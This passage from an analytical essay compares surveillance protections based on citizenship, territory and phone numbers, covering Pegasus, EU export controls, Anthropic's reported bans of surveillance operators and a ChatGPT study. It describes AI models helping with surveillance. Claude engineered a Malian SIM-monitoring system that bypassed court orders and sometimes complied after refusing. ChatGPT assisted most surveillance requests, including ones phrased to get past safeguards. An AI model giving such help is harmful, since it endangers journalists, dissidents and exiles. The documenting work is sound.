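Defenders of the Act can reply that it regulates the Union's internal market and that exports belong in the dual-use regulation. This describes the division between the two laws correctly, but the division leaves a gap. The AI Act bans practices because of what they do to people, whether or not anyone hides them. The dual-use regulation requires a licence for unlisted products only if they are specially designed for covert surveillance and the authority or the exporter has reason to expect repression. A system that openly scores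 citizens on their behaviour can therefore be illegal in Berlin and need no licence for Nairobi. Defenders can also reply that Kenya's elected government should decide what the Kenyan police may use. This is reasonable for a tool with proper legal controls in Kenya, but it does not protect a journalist whom the government wants to silence.

### Whether controls reduce surveillance sales

A licence requirement stops few sales if officials approve almost every application. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent obtained figures from 11 EU countries, which had approved 317 exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14, or about 4 percent. The figures predate Article 5, and they leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal, so the requirement may have prevented more sales than the 14 refused. But governments also have an interest in approving sales.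 The preamble to the 2021 regulation promises guidance for exporters "without impairing the global competitiveness" of European companies.

Enforcement can work when prosecutors take it up. FinFisher, a spyware company in Munich, went out of business in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating whether it had sold software to Turkey without a licence. They charged four former managers in 2023. The investigation began after researchers found the software on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition and campaigners filed a complaint. As with Microsoft and Unit 8200, outsiders discovered the problem, and only after the customer had the technology. Criminal law can put a seller out of business, but a Turkish agency could then buy from another company.

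The evidence from the Entity List is weaker. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019, the year it was listed, to about 89 billion in 2023. The listing restricts what Hikvision can buy from American suppliers, not what it can sell, and much of its business is in China. The listing may have slowed the company's growth, but it did not drive it out of the surveillance trade. The department has also used the list less, and by July 2026 it had gone about nine months without adding anyone. That was the longest pause since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank cited by S&P Global. Over the same period, the office was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

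Even a diligent licensing officer may overlook how an agency will run the system it buys. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and the Chinese platform that police use in Xinjiang. It finds features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as police access to centralized administrative data and staff who do not follow the rules on human oversight. Six cases can't show how common these features are, and the systems differ enormously in the harm they do. But if the danger depends partly on how an agency runs a system, the officer needs to know who at the Nairobi ministry can search the data and who oversees those people. Article 5 gives the officer a reason to find out, but a chip rule based on where a company has its headquarters does not.

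## Pegasus: spyware that was not to be used on American numbers

Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives a government control of somebody's phone, including its messages, location, microphone and camera. NSO sells it only to governments, and every sale abroad needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry. NSO also built a limit into Pegasus that was supposed to stop any customer from using it on American phone numbers.

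### A block that NSO called technical

In *Declaration of Shalev Hulio in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Hulio (2020), NSO's chief executive at the time, told a California court under oath that customers could not use Pegasus against American mobile numbers or any device inside the United States. In July 2021 an NSO spokeswoman repeated that nobody could target American +1 numbers anywhere or foreign phones on American soil. "It is technologically impossible," she wrote, according to Stars and Stripes' *Key question for Americans overseas* (2021).

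Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) uses internal NSO documents, which came out in a lawsuit by WhatsApp, to explain how the restrictions work. Each customer's licence lists the countries it may target, and the system checks a number's country code and the phone's current location against that list. Most customers may not target the United States or Israel, but a customer can add countries if NSO and probably the export authority agree. Amnesty concludes that the American block is a policy, not a technical limitation.

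NSO had already made an exception. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarized by the technology site 9to5Mac, Israel had insisted on the block because it did not want to anger a powerful ally. Israel then licensed a version called Phantom that could attack American numbers, on condition that NSO sold it only to US government agencies. Hulio's statement may have been accurate for foreign customers, but such an attack was possible with Phantom.

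The block therefore protected people with American numbers from foreign governments but left the American government free to buy an exception. By contrast, the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI sought in their Pentagon contracts restrict only the American government.

### What a phone number reveals about its owner

A phone number does not record its owner's nationality. Stars and Stripes reports that databases show a phone's home network and current location, but no central database tracks the nationality of mobile customers. NSO's software therefore could not have checked citizenship automatically and had to use the +1 prefix as a proxy. That prefix is ambiguous, because Canada and much of the Caribbean also use it.

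Suppose each of the five people uses a number from the country where they live.

| | Number | Phone in the United States? | Would the block protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | American | Yes | Yes |
| American living in Berlin | German | No | No |
| German student in Boston | American | Yes | Yes |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | American | Yes | Yes |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | Kenyan | No | No |

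A ban on targeting "American numbers" gives the same results here as a territorial rule, though it sounds like a citizenship rule. It protects the student and the worker, whom OpenAI's clause on "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out, but not the American in Berlin.

Changing a SIM card can change whether someone is protected. If the American in Berlin keeps an Ohio number, the block applies. The student could take an American number home to Germany and stay protected, though neither a citizenship rule nor a territorial rule would protect the student there. The journalist in Nairobi could also, in principle, gain protection by getting an American number.

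### How Britain joined the list

NSO blocked Pegasus from targeting British numbers in August 2020. The Times of Israel's *Israel’s NSO Group has disabled its spyware from hacking UK phones*, citing unnamed sources in The Guardian, reports that the company acted immediately after learning that Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had allegedly used the spyware against his ex-wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. According to Computing's *NSO's Pegasus spyware no longer effective in the UK*, a High Court judge later found that the sheikh's agents had hacked Haya's phone with his "express or implied authority".

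Haya, the daughter of a Jordanian king, had fled to London in 2019. The new block protected foreigners like her as much as British citizens, if they used British numbers. Sabbagh, Pegg and colleagues (2021), in *UAE linked to listing of hundreds of UK phones in Pegasus project*, found more than 400 British numbers on a leaked list of numbers that NSO's customers had identified between 2017 and 2019, before the block was introduced. Being on the list does not prove that a customer hacked the phone.

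NSO reportedly blocked American numbers because Israel feared American anger, and British numbers because NSO faced a scandal in a British court. Neither reason explains why a person in London should have more privacy than a person in Mexico City. NSO made the British change quickly, which suggests it could have protected any country's numbers.

### The embassy staff in Uganda

Stars and Stripes asked NSO about Americans abroad who use foreign numbers, but the spokeswoman's answer did not address them. Less than five months later, on December 3, 2021, news agencies reported that somebody had used Pegasus on the phones of US State Department employees.

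Suderman, Tucker and Bajak (2021), in *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees*, reported that 11 employees were hacked, all of them located in Uganda. Bing and Menn (2021), in *U.S. State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware*, reported at least nine, who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and neither identified the customer responsible. The hacks were the first known use of Pegasus against American government personnel.

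The employees reportedly had iPhones with local numbers, according to Engadget's *NSO spyware was reportedly used to target iPhones of US State Department*. NSO's software did not distinguish an American diplomat using a Ugandan number in Uganda from any other Ugandan phone customer. British officials may have had the same problem. Deibert (2022), who directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, suggested that suspected infections at the Foreign Office could have involved devices abroad with foreign SIM cards.

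A rule based on citizenship rather than phone numbers would have protected the American diplomats, if NSO had found a way to apply it. But some of the 11 employees hacked appear to have been Ugandans working for the State Department, according to the Associated Press' *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* (2021). The rule would not have protected them, though they probably handled some of the same embassy business.

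NSO promised to cut off the customer permanently if an investigation confirmed the hacking. But it has also argued in court that high-ranking government and military officials are always "legitimate intelligence targets" (The Record, *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases*), which would make hacking an ambassador ordinary espionage.

### The people no block covered

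Other people in Uganda, like most of the world, did not even appear to be protected. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, accusing it of trying to infect about 1,400 devices. AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019) reports that more than 100 of them belonged to human rights defenders and journalists. The leaked list contains about 50,000 numbers in more than 50 countries.

According to *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology*, the known targets include Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, and lawyers and anti-corruption activists in Mexico. In Togo, a priest who works on electoral reform compared being targeted to "being undressed in public", in a statement the digital rights group Access Now sent to the US Solicitor General. The targeting has continued. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high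 confidence that somebody used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that this was the first infection of the year that Citizen Lab had confirmed.

NSO did have a rule that, on paper, protected everyone, including the journalist in Nairobi. Hulio told the court that customers must promise to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism, and never to violate human rights. But NSO relied on customers to keep that promise, and Hulio said the company neither operated the system nor knew whom its customers were watching. NSO's software could enforce the rule about American numbers before an attack began, but the human rights rule could be enforced only after somebody discovered the abuse.

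Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer who has reportedly represented NSO, told Berger for *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026) that people hold spyware companies responsible for abuses they cannot control, while "no one will sue the Italian government" for wiretapping. He has a point about control, since a company cannot easily tell a terrorism case from a political one. But some victims do sue governments, and in January 2026 a London dissident won about £3 million from Saudi Arabia over Pegasus. NSO also controlled which countries each customer could reach, so it could have stopped a government with a record of jailing reporters from targeting domestic numbers.

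### The trade listing and Executive Order 14093

The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List on November 3, 2021, a month before the news from Uganda. In the announcement, which Berger quotes, the department accused NSO's customers of targeting "government officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics, and embassy workers". It also said such tools had helped foreign governments repress people beyond their borders. The department thus cited harm to people of any nationality, but the legal ground for the listing was American national security or foreign policy.

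Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, combines the same concerns. It bars federal agencies from operationally using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the U.S. government, such as products used against American officials. It also bars spyware that poses a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. Evidence of that risk includes the use of a product to intimidate activists or journalists of any nationality, or to monitor a U.S. person without legal safeguards.

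If the Kenyan government used a spyware product to silence the journalist in Nairobi, the maker could therefore lose its American government customers. If the American in Berlin were also a reporter, spying on that person would count against the maker on two grounds, as the targeting of an American and of a reporter. But the order restricts only American agencies, so other governments can ignore it, and so can any company that does not want those agencies' business.

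### Who can sue

Foreign victims have had little success in American courts, where nationality and residence matter again. Berger describes a suit by Francesco Corallo, an Italian-born Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean. A judge dismissed it partly because Corallo was a foreigner suing other foreigners over conduct that began abroad. The widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist, lost her appeal in May 2025, partly because she had not specified clearly enough in her complaint where and for how long she had lived in Virginia. NSO denies that its technology played any part in the murder.

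Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, have had more success. A lower court dismissed their case as "entirely foreign", but in July 2025 an appeals court told it to reconsider because the plaintiffs included an American citizen and two American residents. Judges have pointed foreign victims to Israeli courts instead. Berger found four cases there, mostly under secrecy orders, and none had given a victim meaningful redress.

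WhatsApp had the money and the American connection that individual victims lacked. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for breaking computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages, which Hamilton cut to $4 million in October 2025. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

The injunction protects WhatsApp's users whatever their nationality, location or phone number, so it covers the journalist in Nairobi if the journalist uses the app. It is broader than NSO's own block, even though the case concerned WhatsApp's servers and contracts more than anyone's right to privacy. But it applies only to WhatsApp, and Hamilton excluded NSO's government customers from it. NSO could still help a customer reach the journalist's phone some other way.

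Enforcing the injunction has also proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Meta's investigator had linked 23 accounts to NSO, but Meta would not reveal exactly how he had linked them. Hamilton refused the request on October 16, holding that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). A lawyer at Access Now replied that publishing such methods would teach spyware makers how to avoid detection. NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO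 has said the injunction could "force NSO out of business".

### American owners and American buyers

NSO has meanwhile developed closer ties to the United States, whose numbers it blocked. In October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake. The next month it named David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman, a move the press described as part of an effort to get off the Entity List. NSO had also spent more than a million dollars in one year lobbying Congress to reverse the listing, according to Just Security. It was still on the list in June 2026.

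The FBI confirmed in 2022 that it had bought a Pegasus licence, but denied using the software in any investigation. Israel Hayom (2022) cites press reports that the first year cost $5 million and a renewal $4 million. The bureau's director told Congress that the purchase was for research, but internal documents show that the FBI explored using Pegasus in criminal cases (EPIC, *FBI Explored Using Spyware “Pegasus” for Criminal Investigations*, 2022).

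ICE has reportedly obtained Graphite, a rival to Pegasus from Paragon, another company founded in Israel. Paragon has shaped its business to fit American law and interests, according to reports Berger cites, and an American investment group reportedly bought it in 2024. Executive Order 14093 was in force when news of ICE's access broke in September 2025. The order does not ban commercial spyware altogether, and its test for improper use concerns use by foreign governments and other foreign users. If ICE used Graphite on the undocumented worker in Texas, the worker would have to rely on other American law, including the Fourth Amendment, which may not protect them.

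## Claude in Mali, China and Iran: enforcing a universal rule from one country

NSO told an American court that it did not know whom its customers were watching. Anthropic can learn more about its ordinary customers because it can examine what they ask Claude to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, describes surveillance operations that the company found and stopped between January and July. Government bodies, their contractors and commercial vendors had used Claude to watch people in Mali, China, Iran and elsewhere. All of these operations broke Anthropic's usage policy, which bans tracking "a person" without consent and so protects a Malian as much as an American. But Anthropic has to enforce that ban from the United States, against customers who may be hiding their identity and location.

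### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

One customer, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, was working with Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE. With a single subscription, the customer used Claude as the main engineer for Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognize a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric registry.

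The number of SIM cards measures the system's reach. Anthropic does not report how many people the ANSE has investigated. An investigation could have severe consequences, as the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant had the check for an order removed from the part of the system that writes dossiers, where it is off by default. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier without showing that a judge approved it, and the system can keep the data indefinitely. The software change was enough to bypass Mali's existing legal limit on surveillance at home.

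The system selects people by phone network, not by nationality. If the journalist from Nairobi bought a SIM card on a trip to Bamako, the ANSE could compile a dossier on the journalist too. A Malian in Paris with a French number would mostly fall outside it, except for calls and messages to people in Mali.

Claude designed the software but did not analyse the intercepted data. A language model on local equipment writes the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the account, it ended the consultant's design work but could not switch off the finished system. Microsoft could stop hosting Unit 8200's archive, but Anthropic had supplied something closer to an engineer's labour, which a company cannot take back once the customer has the code.

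### Chinese surveillance at home and abroad

Anthropic describes four Chinese cases, two of which involved surveillance of people both inside China and abroad. Domestic surveillance was clearest in a case involving three accounts linked to city-level police and state security. A cyber police unit used Claude to track political sentiment, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Someone at a police academy obtained guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning or closely monitoring their movements.

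The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which produced daily briefings on dissidents and organizations abroad and wrote a manual on using AI for this work. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three cases because it resembles scouting before an operation on the ground. The evidence does not show that an attack followed.

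In another case, one office collected intelligence on religious figures and groups, including senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong. Its dossiers recorded birthplaces, immigration dates and anything the state could use as leverage. This work once took many teams of analysts, but the office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another group, probably a government contractor, used Claude to score between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings on dissidents, minorities and Taiwanese politicians.

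The fourth case took place mostly in Syria. An operator who spoke no Arabic extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to profile people who might inform on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The profiles recorded whether people had money troubles, were separated from their families or had relatives still living in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The same operator planned to discredit exiled Uyghur journalists through mass complaints and bot accounts, but Anthropic does not report whether the plan was carried out.

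The Chinese government designates those Uyghur units as terrorists, so it could describe the Syrian operation as foreign intelligence. Anthropic's exceptions for government customers let selected American agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, which could include studying armed groups in Syria. The public rule forbids both governments from tracking people without consent, but only the American government has an exception. Someone defending this difference could point to the plan against the journalists and to the relatives in Xinjiang, whom Chinese security services can threaten. Those are good reasons to condemn the operation, but they concern how China treats people, not where its targets were.

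### Iranian units and a commercial vendor

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts from two linked Iranian units. It has high confidence that both worked with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and Iranians abroad.

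The other unit, in Qom, used Claude to build tools, including a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed a central system called Arman. Each person's file held a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action".

A separate Iranian operator profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora and also sought information on some Americans. This is the only one of these surveillance cases in which Anthropic specifically mentions profiles of "US persons".

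The commercial vendor was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public sources describe as an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. S2T, or someone acting for it, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leanings and demographic group, such as clerical, military or diaspora, with a confidence rating. The system covered users in Iran and the Persian Gulf and wrote its briefings in formal Arabic, so Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in Gulf countries. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts.

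Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the system was still a pilot, and found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages against real people. The network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. The earlier report makes the identification more convincing than Anthropic's word alone, but it does not show who was going to buy the system.

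### Whom a ban on "domestic" surveillance would have covered

The table shows whom Anthropic's public policy would have covered if it had banned only "domestic" surveillance, the word in its proposed Pentagon limit. "Domestic" refers first to the seller's country, the United States, and then to the customer's. In each case, people are covered if they are in that country or are its citizens.

| Who watched | Whom they watched | "Domestic" to the seller (United States) | "Domestic" to the customer |
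|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Not covered, except any Americans | Covered |
| Chinese cyber police and a police academy member | People in China, including 10 named citizens | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese state security bureau | Activists abroad | Only Americans or people in the United States | Only those who are Chinese citizens |
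| Chinese religious affairs office | Clergy, Tibetan exiles, Falun Gong, Taiwanese Christians | Only Americans or people in the United States | Only people in China or Chinese citizens; disputed for Taiwan |
| Probable Chinese contractor | Uyghurs in Syria and exiled journalists | Only Americans or people in the United States | Only those who are Chinese citizens |
| Two Iranian units | People in Iran and 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Only Americans or people in the United States | People in Iran; abroad, only Iranian citizens |
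| Separate Iranian operator | Israelis and the Jewish diaspora | Only Americans or people in the United States | Not covered, except any Iranian citizens |
| S2T, the commercial vendor | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not covered, except any Americans | Depends on whether the customer is S2T or its Gulf buyer |

If "domestic" meant American, the ban would have allowed nearly everything in the table. If it meant the customer's own country, the ban would have protected most of the people in Mali and those the Chinese police and the Iranian units watched at home. It would have protected exiles much less. Some have given up their old nationality, and a Tibetan born in India may never have had a Chinese passport. These people may be in danger because of where they or their parents came from, even though they are foreigners to the government watching them.

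S2T raises a different problem for a ban that protects only people in the customer's home country. Anthropic's customer was a vendor, so its home country would be Israel or Singapore, and the ban would protect nobody in the Gulf. If Anthropic instead treated the probable final buyer as the customer, a Gulf government could not watch its own residents but could watch people in Iran. The universal rule in Anthropic's usage policy avoids both problems because Anthropic can forbid the work without knowing the target's nationality or the final buyer.

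The ban also covers customers that are not governments. Anthropic's chapter on influence campaigns describes a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The network took data from more than 500 social media channels and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Both the Iranian government and its opponents could therefore hold files on the same person.

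### Refusals, bans and rules about location

Claude sometimes refused. It declined several requests from the Syrian operation for help with covert interrogation and creating fake identities on a large scale. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it often built the software they asked for. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to write a report but later produced the guidance naming 10 citizens, and in another it complied over many sessions. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the failures to improve them.

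Requests for software are harder to judge than requests to profile someone. A tool that sorts call records could help a phone company find billing errors or help an intelligence service find a journalist, and the code may look much the same. The request may not mention a target, so a model that tried to apply a citizenship rule would have even less evidence of the target's citizenship.

Bans are more reliable because Anthropic controls the accounts, but they usually come after the customer has obtained something useful. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in every case, improved its detection and, where appropriate, shared information with other companies and the authorities. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some customers moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement hindered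 them. Anthropic cannot ban anyone from using those models. According to Klein, AI is making state surveillance cheaper more than it is changing whom governments target. If so, a ban makes surveillance more expensive for a while but does not change who is targeted.

Anthropic's third tool depends on where customers are. Its Supported Regions Policy excludes China and Iran, so the Iranian units broke the rules just by having accounts. A customer's location is easier to establish than what it intends to do with software, but customers can hide where they are. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) notes that some of the operators used virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be elsewhere.

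Anthropic's ownership rule also excludes businesses controlled from unsupported countries, so a Chinese-owned contractor in Singapore could not use Claude either. The rule would not obviously exclude S2T, and Anthropic does not cite either rule against the consultant in Bamako. For customers like these, enforcement depends on whether Anthropic notices what they are doing.

Like a state's export controls, rules about location and ownership can exclude people who do no surveillance. They shut out the Iranian security services, but also an Iranian lawyer who wants Claude's help to defend someone the services have arrested. Anthropic can reasonably answer that, from California, it cannot reliably tell the two apart, and that Chinese or Iranian authorities could pressure any local customer. Even so, the rules deny Claude to the people under surveillance as well as to those who watch them.

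The June 2026 export order against Anthropic would not have prevented these operations either. It covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas the surveillance cases involved the company's less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

### Which governments appear in the evidence

All of this comes from Anthropic's reporting on its own service. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common government surveillance with Claude is or which governments do it most. It could not always tell who was behind an account. It has only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security carried out the Syrian operation, and medium confidence that a contractor wrote the daily news briefings.

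None of the surveillance cases involves the intelligence service of an American ally. The closest case is an influence campaign that Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. The operator compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, as well as dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Anthropic banned the account, so it sometimes acts against officials of friendly governments.

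Allied intelligence services may be absent from the list of cases because they have not misused Claude, or because Anthropic has not detected or published their misuse. Some may use other companies' models, or have contracts that permit what the public policy forbids. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so its investigators would probably never learn of an operation on classified military networks. Chinese and Iranian customers, by contrast, have to use ordinary accounts that they are not supposed to have. The list therefore depends partly on which uses Anthropic can see.

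### Proposals from Citizen Lab

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of Citizen Lab call on AI companies to do more about governments that use American technology against people across borders. They want companies to treat transnational repression, a government's attempts to intimidate or silence exiles and diaspora communities, as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns. The cases in the table support this, because exiles are the people most likely to be left out under either meaning of "domestic". A separate category would not help the mobile customers in Mali, who need protection from their own government.

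*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* credits Anthropic with publishing unusually detailed evidence and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be facing similar operations. Without standard reporting, outsiders cannot compare the companies. OpenAI has published at least one such case. In February 2025 it banned accounts, which it attributed to China, for using ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring human rights protests abroad.

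Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn whole communities at risk, in languages and formats their members understand. Google and Apple already alert their own users to government attacks, but a Uyghur journalist profiled with Claude may never have used it, so Anthropic might not have an address to send a warning to. The researchers also ask companies to preserve evidence, which could help victims who later go to court.

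Companies would detect such operations by looking for a combination of activities instead of obvious words about repression. A customer that monitors social media, works out where people are, lists their weaknesses and infers their politics is probably doing more than market research. But journalists and human rights investigators also locate people and map their connections, sometimes to identify the officials responsible for abuses. A company that flags the combination will still have to decide which customers to trust, and may resort to judging them by their country.

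Two of the three researchers, Anstis and Michaelsen, had addressed that danger in earlier work on governments' responses, *How to Combat Transnational Repression*. They call for a "country-agnostic approach" that puts victims' safety ahead of the offending state's strategic importance. For an AI company, this would mean investigating an ally's intelligence service as readily as China's. By November 8, none of the four companies had publicly responded to the proposals.

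### Testing ChatGPT's answers

Anthropic's cases show what some governments obtained from Claude, but not how a model responds to surveillance requests in general. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tried 110 requests on the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of task, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing code and inferring private facts. Half were in plain language, and the other half were written to get past the safeguards.

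ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 66 percent overall. It helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Some answers began with a refusal but then gave useful guidance. For 35 of the 40 disguised requests it helped with, ChatGPT neither mentioned a legal or ethical concern nor suggested an alternative that would better protect privacy.

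These figures describe the 110 requests, not everything people ask ChatGPT. The plain and disguised sets contained different requests, so the gap between them does not measure how much the disguise helped. One person classified the answers, although classifications by two AI models matched that person's between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model the public site uses, so the test is difficult to repeat. Hussain and Vincent also accept that much of the information is available elsewhere. The Malian case fits well with their argument that ChatGPT contributes by gathering it in one place and adapting it to the user's needs, which would help a government with few engineers more than one with many.

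The study did not vary the target's nationality. Hussain and Vincent sorted their requests by the capability involved, and only a few mentioned foreigners or immigration status. In one, ChatGPT described data sources and methods for identifying foreign nationals at political rallies, which could put the German student in Boston at risk. In two others, it declined to infer people's immigration status or to identify undocumented immigrants, refusals that would help the worker in Texas. Three requests about different tasks cannot show whether the model treats foreigners worse than citizens, particularly as the study did not include the same requests about citizens.

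Researchers could run a simple test of whether a model applies a universal rule equally. They would ask it to reconstruct the movements of each of the five people from the same data, changing only the description of the target and the government making the request. The results would show whether the model refuses more readily when the target is the American in Ohio than when it is the journalist in Nairobi. SocialHarmBench, an earlier set of 585 requests that includes surveillance and spans 34 countries, might be a good starting point.

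## Arguments for protecting compatriots first and for protecting everyone

If that test showed that a model refused more readily when the target was the American in Ohio, researchers would still have to decide whether the difference was a fault. Many people believe that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and most of the limits discussed so far reflect that belief. Philosophers have argued about such duties for decades, mainly in debates about wealth and foreign aid. Lawyers took up the question for surveillance in 2013, after Edward Snowden disclosed how many foreign communications the NSA was collecting.

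### Duties among fellow citizens

The political philosopher David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defends giving compatriots some priority. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Members of a group have special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself, does not rest on injustice, and could not be the kind of group it is without those duties.
- Nations can meet these conditions, because a shared identity matters to people and helps them to run a democracy and pursue social justice.
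- Compatriots therefore have duties to each other that they do not have to foreigners.

Friendship is an easier example of the same idea, since someone who did no more for friends than for strangers could hardly be said to have friends.

Critics of favouring compatriots object that most compatriots never meet and that nobody chooses where to be born. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller replies to Nils Holtug that calling national membership "morally arbitrary" assumes what it is meant to prove. People do not choose their parents either, and few think they owe them nothing. Race is a more awkward comparison for Miller, since nobody chooses it and most people condemn favouritism based on it. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, places nationality between family and race and thinks it closely resembles neither.

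McMahan also explains why favouring compatriots need not imply that foreigners are worth less. On the common-sense view he describes, everyone has basic duties to everyone else, and special relationships add further duties. Miller similarly holds that a country may not violate the basic rights of foreigners to benefit its own citizens.

Miller's argument therefore supports extra protection for the two Americans, in Ohio and in Berlin. Whether it also permits surveillance of the journalist in Nairobi depends on whether privacy is one of those basic rights, and people who otherwise agree with Miller could disagree about that. If an agency reads one of the journalist's emails and does nothing with it, the loss may seem minor. But if the agency compiles a file that leads to the journalist's arrest, it has helped to violate a right that almost anyone would consider basic.

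### The state's power over its own people

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel base their arguments on the state's use of force rather than on shared identity. Both wrote essays asking why a government should reduce economic inequality among its own citizens but not across the world. Neither essay is about surveillance, so the argument below extends their reasoning to it.

Blake argued in 2001 that a state constantly forces people to do things, such as pay taxes and obey courts, and owes them a justification they could accept. Nagel added in 2005 that citizens also, in a sense, make the law. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes his description of citizens as both subjects and "those in whose name its authority is exercised". A state asks no such acceptance from outsiders. Nagel thinks it is enough to tell them that its policies "do not violate their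 prepolitical human rights", meaning rights people have before any government grants them.

Applied to surveillance, the argument would be:

- A state owes a special justification to the people it forces to obey its laws.
- It forces its own people to obey, but not foreigners in other countries.
- So it must justify watching its own people in a way that it need not justify watching foreigners abroad.

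The first difficulty with using this argument to defend a citizenship rule is that it also covers non-citizens on American soil. The German student in Boston and the undocumented worker in Texas have to obey American law. The government can also detain and deport the worker, which it may not do to the American in Ohio. If force is what requires justification, the worker has at least as strong a claim as a citizen, and the argument supports a territorial rule rather than clauses that protect only "U.S. persons and nationals".

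Someone could answer that the student and the worker are subjects of American law but not its authors, since they cannot vote. That answer makes Nagel's argument less attractive. Participants in the Pomona class wondered whether people in a dictatorship would then have a weaker claim to equality than people in a democracy, because they have less responsibility for the rules. The notes call this "a perverse result". It would be worse for surveillance, since people who cannot vote their government out have more reason to fear the files it keeps on them.

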